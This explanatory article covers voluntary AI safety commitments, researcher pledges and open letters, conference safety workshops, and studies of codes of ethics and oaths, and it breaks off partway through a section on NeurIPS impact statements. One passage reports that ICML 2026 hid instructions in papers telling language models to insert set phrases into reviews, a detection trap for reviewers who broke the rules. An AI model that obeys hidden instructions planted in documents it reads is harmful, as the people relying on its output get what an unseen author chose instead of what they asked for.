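# Voluntary safety commitments by AI researchers and companies, and safety workshops at machine-learning conferences

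## What is a voluntary commitment, and how could we tell whether it changed anything?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a person or organisation makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. In artificial intelligence (AI), these promises mostly concern safety: testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, letting outsiders look for flaws, or refusing certain kinds of work. Governments have relied on them heavily. Fifteen AI companies made a set of promises to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's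 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

A public statement, unlike a voluntary commitment, is a signed text that gives an opinion or asks others to act without binding the signers. Examples include an open letter urging governments to regulate AI and a declaration that AI could endanger humanity. Newspapers often report statements and commitments together, but a reader can tell them apart by asking whether a signer could do anything next year that would break the text. If not, the text is a statement. It may still influence people, but the signers can't keep or break it. Some documents contain both statements and promises, and only the promises can be checked.

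Promises by individuals also work differently from promises by companies. A researcher who promises never to work on weapons controls their own labour, which is all the promise covers. But outsiders seldom know what a particular person works on, and an employer can give the refused task to someone else, so every signer could keep the promise while the work went ahead on schedule. A company controls much more, including whether a product ships at all. But its promise has to survive budgets, deadlines and changes of management, and the people who carry it out may not be the people who made it.

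The company promises that matter most here come from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can check such promises mainly through external audits and scorecards. In an external audit, an outside body examines the company's conduct. A scorecard is a study that turns promises into indicators and grades companies on them, usually using only public documents.

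### Conferences, main tracks and workshops

Researchers can also influence each other by holding meetings, which involves no promise. Three annual conferences dominate machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data: NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three are large. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 in-person attendees in Seoul in July 2026, and general registration sold out for the first time.

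The main track is the part of a conference that publishes fully peer-reviewed papers. Under the NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers (2026), authors submit up to nine pages of text with their names removed, and the reviewers are also anonymous. The authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers discuss the replies, and an area chair (a researcher who oversees a batch of papers) decides with a more senior colleague whether to accept the paper. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions in 2026, or about 27%. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 24.5%. Main-track papers in this field largely serve the purpose that journal articles serve in others, and jobs and promotions depend on them.

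Volunteers propose and run workshops, which are one-day themed meetings attached to the conference. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) limits proposals to three pages on the topic and two on the organisers, of whom there may be at most eight. The proposal has to explain why the topic matters, how the day will leave room for discussion, and why the workshop should happen now. Reviewers assess it in writing, but the workshop chairs choose by consensus rather than simply adding up the scores. NeurIPS pays no travel costs for organisers or speakers, though some past workshops found outside money for speakers, according to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026).

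Workshop chairs have a lot of discretion. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe how the two of them chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals without outside reviewers. They found about 70 proposals good enough to run, and say some of the final cuts reflected their "personal taste as scientists". Araujo, Dieng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* that the supply of rooms sets the total. Chairs also limit repetition. When several strong proposals cover similar topics, ICLR picks one, while NeurIPS may take one or two. The number of safety workshops in a given year is therefore a poor gauge of how many researchers care about safety, because interest could double while the number of rooms for it stayed the same.

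Workshop papers count for less than main-track papers, by design. At NeurIPS they are all non-archival, so they do not appear in the conference's proceedings, and authors can submit the same work to the main track. They do usually get some review, and the NeurIPS guidance asks organisers to line up enough reviewers for three reports per paper. The format gives unfinished work an early hearing. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), a call for papers on the inner workings of neural networks, invites work "at any stage" for this reason. When a conference accepts a workshop, it judges the topic worth a room for a day, but neither the conference nor the attendees promise to do anything differently.

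Studies of researchers' behaviour often use two more terms. A safety paper is one that a study classes as being about preventing harm from advanced AI. The exact rule differs between studies, which affects how many safety papers they count. An impact statement is a passage in a research paper about how the work might affect society. If a conference requires one for submission, including it is not a voluntary commitment.

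### Why keep a promise that no law enforces?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties for non-compliance. Any pressure to comply has to come from somewhere else.

Reputation is the most obvious reason for a company to keep a voluntary commitment. A company that sells AI to hospitals and banks needs them to believe what it says, and breaking one promise gives them reason to doubt the next. At the signing of the 2026 accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial case by saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." Skilled researchers and large customers may have the most leverage, and neither group needs a regulator's permission to act. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor if they think their employer has misled them, and large customers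 can take their contracts elsewhere.

Companies may also keep their voluntary promises to avoid regulation, since legislators have a reason to replace those promises with law if they visibly fail. The 2026 accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. This motive is only as strong as the threat of law, so it is weak for a company that expects no law whatever it does.

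Rivals matter because safety work takes time. Suppose a company delays a model by two months to test it. It loses little if its competitors do the same, but it may lose customers for good if they release at once. A company might therefore be willing to test if the others do, and break its promise only because it doubts they will keep theirs. A joint signing ceremony helps a bit with this, but reliable information about what the others are doing would help more.

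Finally, a company's public promise can have legal consequences even if no law required the company to make it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates unfair or deceptive advertising, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes. A company that tells customers it runs a particular safety test, but doesn't run it, could face a claim that it deceived them. Such a claim is easier to bring over a specific, factual statement like "We test every model for X before release" than over "we take safety seriously", which can hardly be false.

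All of this fits into one inequality. Let *C* be what it costs the company to keep the promise, *p* the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and *F* the penalty the company suffers if they do, in lost trust, staff, sales, lawsuits or new laws. A company that weighs only these things keeps its promise when

*C* < *p* × *F*.

In an invented example, keeping a promise costs a company 100, and being caught breaking it would cost 200. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 200 = 60, which is less than 100, so the company breaks the promise. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the expected penalty is 160, so the company keeps it, even though its motives and the size of the penalty are the same. The break-even point is a detection chance of 0.5. If detection stayed at 0.3, the company would keep the promise only if the penalty rose above 333 or the cost of keeping it fell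 below 60.

Of the reasons above, reputation, staff, customers, liability and the threat of regulation all add to *F*. Confidence that rivals will also be cautious lowers *C*, because much of the cost of caution is business lost to less cautious companies. External audits raise *p*, so it matters who designs them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the 2026 accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight, which in these terms means they can influence *p*, their own chance of detection.

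The inequality is crude. It treats the company as a single calculator, although its executives disagree and some may keep promises on principle. It also leaves out the option of rewriting a commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, points out that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that no institution can compel them to change, delay or withdraw a release. If a company can easily weaken a promise before breaching it, the penalty for a breach hardly matters. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, goes further. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She may be right about the record so far, but the inequality implies only that voluntary promises fail when keeping them is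 a heavy burden and breaches are hard to detect or lightly penalized.

### Compliance and effect

A company will keep a promise without any risk of detection or penalty in one case, when it was going to do what it promised anyway. *C* is then zero or less, and the promise is pointless because it doesn't change what the company does.

Whether signers complied with a commitment is a separate question from whether the commitment had an effect. Compliance means doing what was promised, whatever the reason. Effect means the difference between what signers did and what they would have done without signing. Compliance is observable in principle, but the effect cannot be observed directly because nobody can see what the signers would have done otherwise. The usual substitute is to compare them with companies that did not sign.

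Here is an invented example. Ten companies sign a promise to follow some safety practice, and ten similar companies do not.

| | Followed the practice before | Followed it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signers | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 10 non-signers | 4 | 5 | +1 |

After the commitment, signers' compliance is 80%, which is 30 percentage points higher than non-signers', but the gap was the same before anyone signed. Comparing the groups only afterwards could therefore make the promise appear responsible for a difference that already existed. Looking only at signers could also mislead, because their compliance rose from 70% to 80% while non-signers' rose by the same amount without a promise. Subtracting the non-signers' change from the signers' gives an estimated effect of 10 − 10 = 0 percentage points.

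Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the promise, the signers would have changed by as much as the non-signers did. The estimate could be wrong for several reasons. The extra non-signer may have adopted the practice because the signers made it normal, in which case the promise affected both groups and the estimate misses that effect. Some signers may have adopted the practice shortly beforehand because they knew the signing was coming, so the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. And with ten companies in each group, one company's decision shifts the estimate by ten percentage points. A zero from data like these is weak evidence that the promise did nothing, but it is a good reason not to read the 80% as a success.

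A commitment can also have a large effect despite low compliance. Suppose none of the ten signers followed the practice before signing, four do afterwards, and no non-signer does at either time. Only 40% of signers complied, but the estimated effect is 40 percentage points, much larger than in the first example.

A company may keep a promise without changing what it does. Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. Every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do. Market forces clearly reward such reporting anyway, as Wang and colleagues note, because it is hard to sell a product without describing it. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify whether they have done anything they would not otherwise have done. A record of each company's practices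 on the day before it signed would be even more useful, because a company is not impartial about what it would have done otherwise.

### What makes the evidence misleading

A company that already follows a practice gives up nothing by promising it, so early signers tend to be the ones that needed the promise least. In the White House case, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged scores of 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The first group had slightly longer to publish its documents, but both had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Without scores from before the signing, nobody can tell how much of the gap the promises created. The same problem applies to workshops, since researchers who attend one on safety were probably already interested in safety.

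Vaguely worded commitments are easy to satisfy. One of the White House commitments has companies "commit generally" to protecting children, among other things. Meta earned the point for this through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. The graders chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. That choice is defensible given how little the text specified, but another team could have decided otherwise. Two graders working independently agreed on 363 of 480 scores, and they name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. Some promises were even easier to keep, and several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

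The graders could score only conduct that was publicly disclosed. Eleven of the 16 companies received zero for protecting their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. A zero means that the graders did not find enough public evidence. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how, and there are sound security reasons for saying little, so some of the eleven may have excellent protections. A company can also raise its score by publishing more while changing nothing else. If signing a commitment makes companies publish more about safety, even a careful before-and-after comparison with non-signers could show an effect when only the companies' disclosures had changed.

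## What have AI researchers promised, and what did the signers do afterwards?

Between 2017 and 2026, AI researchers signed seven widely reported texts about the dangers of AI. Only two, a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and a 2024 set of commitments on protein design, contain clear promises about the signers' own work. In the other five, the signers give an opinion or ask companies and governments to act.

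### What the signers put their names to

The oldest text is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference held that year at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, coordinated the drafting. The list has gathered 5,720 signatures; an earlier tally had 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people. Nearly every principle uses the word "should", and many leave out who should act, as in "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The principle on racing comes closest to a promise: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Even this is only advice, so a signer who later ran a team that cut corners would not have broken a promise.

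The Future of Life Institute launched its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. In *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals among the first signers. Much of the pledge is opinion and appeals to governments for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. But because those laws didn't exist, the signers also made a voluntary commitment to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of the weapons.

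Two statements followed in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, and none of the signers promised in it to stop working on such systems themselves.

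On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Tech Newsday's *AI experts advocate mitigating extinction risk* (2023) put the number of signers at over 350. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among them. Both companies were building AI, and signing did not require either man to change anything about his company.

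Protein designers made more specific promises. They use AI to invent proteins that don't exist in nature, mostly for medicines and vaccines, and the same tools might help someone make a biological weapon. On 8 March 2024 they published a statement with more than 90 signers, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). A week later Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) counted 154, and over 170 leaders of research teams eventually signed. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that they promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm" or make misuse of their technologies possible. Most of the statement's ten voluntary commitments concern what happens in the signers' own laboratories.

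In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute appealed to governments again, with a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. By August 2026 there were 134,015, most of whom presumably had no superintelligence project of their own to stop. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, described the text as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" in Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

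In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who direct the research they were asking the government to help control. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) linked the timing to a hacking scandal involving autonomous AI.

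One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained why in a comment beside his signature. He wrote that everyone would benefit from going slower, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." That reasonably explains why nobody promised to stop alone, but not why none of the five statements contains a conditional promise, such as "I will stop working on automated AI research if the other labs' researchers do too." Signers wouldn't have to act on such a promise until the others joined, and it would show governments how much support a slowdown had.

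### Autonomous weapons and Google's change of policy

Most signers of the weapons pledge probably kept it, because most were never going to build weapons. The organisations that signed are largely universities, professional societies and small technology firms. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won't automate murder, with one notable exception* pointed out at the time that the main makers of drones for the US military, including Northrop Grumman, Boeing and General Atomics, had not signed.

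The promise was also narrow. Conn defined the weapons it covered as ones that identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. That left out the drones of 2018, which had human operators, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signer could therefore do a lot of military work and still keep the pledge.

The signers include several whose companies later sold AI to the military. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, and Elon Musk also signed as individuals. Google itself is not on the list.

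Google had made a separate promise in 2018, when it published AI principles days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons designed to hurt people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This went further than the pledge, since it also covered weapons under human control. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to its promise, and that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as search and rescue.

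In February 2025 Google removed both bars, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had published standards that companies could use as guidance. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They believed that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security.

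The first two are reasons to revise a seven-year-old document, but only the argument about competition and security explains why Google dropped the bar on weapons. In place of the bar, Google said it would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. Because Google makes that assessment itself, an outsider can no longer show that it broke its rule by finding a weapons contract.

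Removing the ban didn't break the weapons pledge, which Hassabis had signed separately and Google could not rewrite. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the total, had already signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to Nover, a writer for GZERO Media. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". This work does not necessarily involve weapons that choose their own targets.

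The contractual limits on such weapons became a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop them and allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused. Alex Turner, who worked at DeepMind and tried to stop Google from accepting similar terms, gives his account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He is not a neutral source, but he names the people involved and dates most of what he describes.

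Turner posted a message against "all lawful use" in a staff channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with hearts. He contacted them privately, and within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition to Dean. In March, Dean co-signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer instead. Hassabis forwarded it to senior policy staff, who by Turner's account did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner wrote in Transformer that Google never announced the deal internally and that he learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 at night. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. Turner says Google's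 deal contains no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Whether DeepMind and its founders broke their promise depends on what "support" means. Turner argues that Google supported autonomous weapons by supplying its AI, without any limits, to a customer that had just tried to force another supplier to drop its limits on such weapons. But nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon uses Google's models in a weapon that kills without a human decision, and a general-purpose model has many other military uses. According to Turner, Hassabis's position is that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

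The defence would be much stronger if the contract ruled out autonomous weapons. If Turner is right that it doesn't, DeepMind can keep its pledge only as long as the Pentagon chooses not to use the models that way. The work runs on classified networks, so outsiders couldn't tell if that changed.

Turner wrote in his newsletter that the pledge's signers at Google had three honest options: "explain, renounce the pledge, or quit." Dean left on 5 August 2026, three weeks after the essay appeared. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he and several colleagues were starting a company in which Google would invest. In a note added to his essay, Turner credited Dean with honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal. If Dean left mainly to start a company, he complied with the pledge, but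 it had no effect on him. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the day Dean left but stayed as chairman.

Others have been more explicit about why they left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over DeepMind's current military contracts. But people can quit over military work without having signed a pledge, so resignations are poor evidence that the pledge had any effect.

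Musk's case looks closer to a breach. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX and xAI, which Musk runs, were competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop autonomous drone swarms that respond to voice commands. Bloomberg's sources said the drones would do more than reconnaissance. Unlike an ordinary engineer who signs a pledge, Musk can stop his companies from taking on the work. Under the narrow definition, he still might not have broken the pledge, because a person who gives a swarm spoken orders might also approve each strike. Tangermann reports no explanation from Musk for the change.

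The pledge's effect is harder to judge than the effects of oaths and codes of conduct in experiments, where researchers can assign people at random. The available comparison covers only two companies, so it can't establish much. Google's AI lab signed the pledge, and Google accepted a deal that, by Turner's account, had no limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic isn't among the organisations that signed, and it refused to give up its limits. If signing had a large effect on companies, we would expect the opposite, though the pledge may have made Dean more willing to sign the brief.

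### Protein designers and the DNA they buy

The protein designers promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening practices, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. This is their most checkable promise. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. To do that, a laboratory normally orders synthetic DNA that encodes the protein and puts it into cells, which then produce the protein. The signers therefore regarded DNA manufacture as a key checkpoint, The Decoder reports. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse to fill a suspicious one.

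This promise works indirectly, through the market. If well-funded laboratories buy only from suppliers that screen, the suppliers that don't will lose business and have a reason to start. The direct effect is likely to be small, because someone planning a poisoning is unlikely to sign, and the Nobel laureates who did sign are unlikely to order a toxin by mistake. How much difference the promise makes also depends on which suppliers the signers used before. The phrase "industry-standard" suggests that many suppliers were already screening, in which case most signers could keep the promise without changing suppliers.

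Other commitments are more demanding. The signers are supposed to review new AI models for safety and security before releasing them, and to issue reports about their research practices, according to GeekWire. They also agreed to report concerning research by others, which could be awkward because the researchers they report may also review their grant applications.

The published descriptions provide for no inspections or penalties, and the signers' universities are not bound, because the scientists signed without implying their institutions' endorsement. The organisers chose this approach deliberately. After the October 2023 meeting in Seattle that led to the statement, the Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* argued that voluntary commitments can help establish community standards and encourage ethical behaviour by individual scientists. That is plausible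 in a small field where the leaders know each other, since a colleague's bad opinion matters even if no regulator is watching.

The signers have kept at least part of their promise to review the commitments regularly and develop new ones. In January 2025, ten months after the launch, scientists and policymakers met for a public event and a workshop the next day. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and Sentinel Bio among the backers. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* summarises the participants' recommendations, the first of which is to make DNA screening "AI-resilient". AI can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence, and a supplier that only looks for familiar sequences would ship the DNA for it. The signers' promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders could therefore protect less each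 year, even if they keep it.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of whether the signers buy their DNA as promised, although one would be fairly simple to run, since there are fewer than 200 research groups and each has purchase records. The nearest thing is the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, which lists the safety steps reported by developers of biological AI tools. Its entry for AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, says that the developers consulted experts and tested for dangerous uses. But the repository covers tools rather than signers, and includes only what developers choose to make public. It is therefore mostly unknown whether the protein designers have kept their promises, or what effect the promises have had.

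### Six months after the pause letter

The labs did not pause. In September 2023, when the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies were "recklessly rushing to build more and more powerful systems". He said the companies acknowledged that a pause might be necessary but would not say when or how one might happen. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which quotes him, also lists what governments had done since March. The EU had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety for that autumn.

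The letter's signers disagreed about what this amounted to. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, saw "a groundswell of alarm" and governments open to dialogue. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, said there had been a lot of talk and photo opportunities but "no new laws have passed."

Both were describing the same six months accurately. It is much harder to say how much of the activity the letter caused. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT a few months before the letter appeared, and politicians could notice that without 30,000 signatures. The EU adopted its AI law in 2024, but the European Commission had proposed the first draft in 2021, two years before the letter. The timing shows at most that the letter added to pressure that was already building. It may have influenced what the hearings were about more than whether they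 took place.

### Did the statements move governments?

Organisers of open letters could fairly object that a statement isn't meant as a promise. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that 600 of a company's 1,000 engineers want a slowdown, and each would speak up if at least 300 colleagues agreed. If each of them guesses that only 50 agree, all 600 stay quiet. Publishing a list of their names would remove the reason for silence without changing anyone's opinion of AI. The organisers still need people who are willing to sign first, and they can find them by collecting names in private, much as Turner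 did with his colleagues' hearts.

According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble to the extinction statement said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement aimed to "open up discussion". The statements have probably helped with this. An engineer at a frontier company who worries about losing control of AI can now point to 1,171 colleagues across the industry, including several of its leaders.

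Public agreement doesn't always lead to action, even among people who care about the subject. Turner describes a conference in Paris in February 2026, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Someone asked for a show of hands on whether the association should issue a statement backing Anthropic's right to do business freely. Nearly everyone raised a hand, and the whole hall could see it, so the agreement was close to common knowledge. By Turner's account, the association's leaders then dropped a promised poll of members and never issued a statement.

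Governments have moved slowly on autonomous weapons, the subject researchers have pressed them on longest. By April 2018, 26 countries had announced support for some kind of ban, according to Conn, and the pledge's web page now lists 30. In September 2026, eight years after the pledge, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty, which the Future of Life Institute described as a first for government leaders. The US government had meanwhile pushed in the opposite direction by pressing Anthropic to give up its contractual limits.

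There has been more talk than action on the pace of AI development. World leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September 2026, and the Future of Life Institute welcomed this but wanted "practical solutions". The *Pacing the Frontier* signers had addressed their request to the US government, which brought the leading companies to the White House that same month. Six American companies agreed to a voluntary accord with the government, much less than the international effort the 1,171 employees had asked for. Schulman had also written that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate "even before the USG gets involved". His fellow signers who lead those labs could have started that work without petitioning anyone.

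## Do codes, oaths and required impact statements change what individuals do?

Unlike the weapons pledge, codes and oaths are easy to study in randomised experiments, but the main experiments tested software developers and ordinary internet users, not AI researchers choosing a project. The best evidence on AI researchers comes from NeurIPS, which in 2020 required all authors to write about the consequences of their work and dropped the requirement a year later.

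### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works that way by giving 11 short dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. They adapted most of the dilemmas from questions developers had posted on a public forum. One was whether to copy work data onto a personal drive to finish a job at home.

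Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, picked at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

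The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap of less than roughly 19 percentage points on an evenly split dilemma could be due to chance, even before correcting for the 11 tests. The widest gap, on a question about intellectual property, was 21 points, and it wasn't significant after the correction. An effect was also harder to detect because the control group had been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code's text adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

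Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal made more of a difference than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned it said they would build the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from principles. That is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

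### Swearing an oath

An oath is more demanding than a code because people have to say that they will behave. Business has several, including the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath, and IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) describes the earlier evidence on such oaths as mixed. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths that a group of 44 researchers had proposed and selected. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the other 11 did not.

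This doesn't contradict the result for the ACM code. Zickfeld's team averaged nearly 1,000 people per condition, enough to detect effects too small to find among 105 developers. Even if the code had improved developers' decisions by five points, McNamara and colleagues would very likely have missed it.

Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer. This should worry people who draft pledges, because they usually choose the wording by judgement, and about half of the oaths that experts selected for this test had no detectable benefit.

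The result probably applies only weakly to a researcher choosing a project. The players took the oath just before they acted, and they knew what an honest tax return was. A researcher chooses over months, may disagree with colleagues about whether the project is harmful, and could lose a publication or a job by turning it down. An oath might work better for narrow decisions like the protein designers' choice of DNA supplier, where the right action is clear and the designers could reread the promise before ordering.

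Some machine-learning researchers broke a reviewing rule that they had some say in choosing. ICML 2026 had two policies on how reviewers could use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. One banned them, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their prose, but not to judge the work. According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, reviewers declared which policy they wanted to follow, and the organisers hid text in the submitted papers instructing LLMs to put particular phrases into a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke the rules. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

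At least 398 reviewers broke the rules despite having declared a policy. The true number was probably higher, since a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the LLM's text. The declaration may have led some other reviewers to comply, but a count of offenders doesn't measure that effect. Next year's reviewers have a stronger reason to comply, because they know that ICML can detect a breach and that they may lose a paper for it.

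### What authors wrote when NeurIPS required it

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering benefits and harms. The section didn't count towards the page limit. The organisers did not make clear what would happen to authors who did it badly. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that NeurIPS said on one official page that it would not reject a paper solely for its statement, and on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

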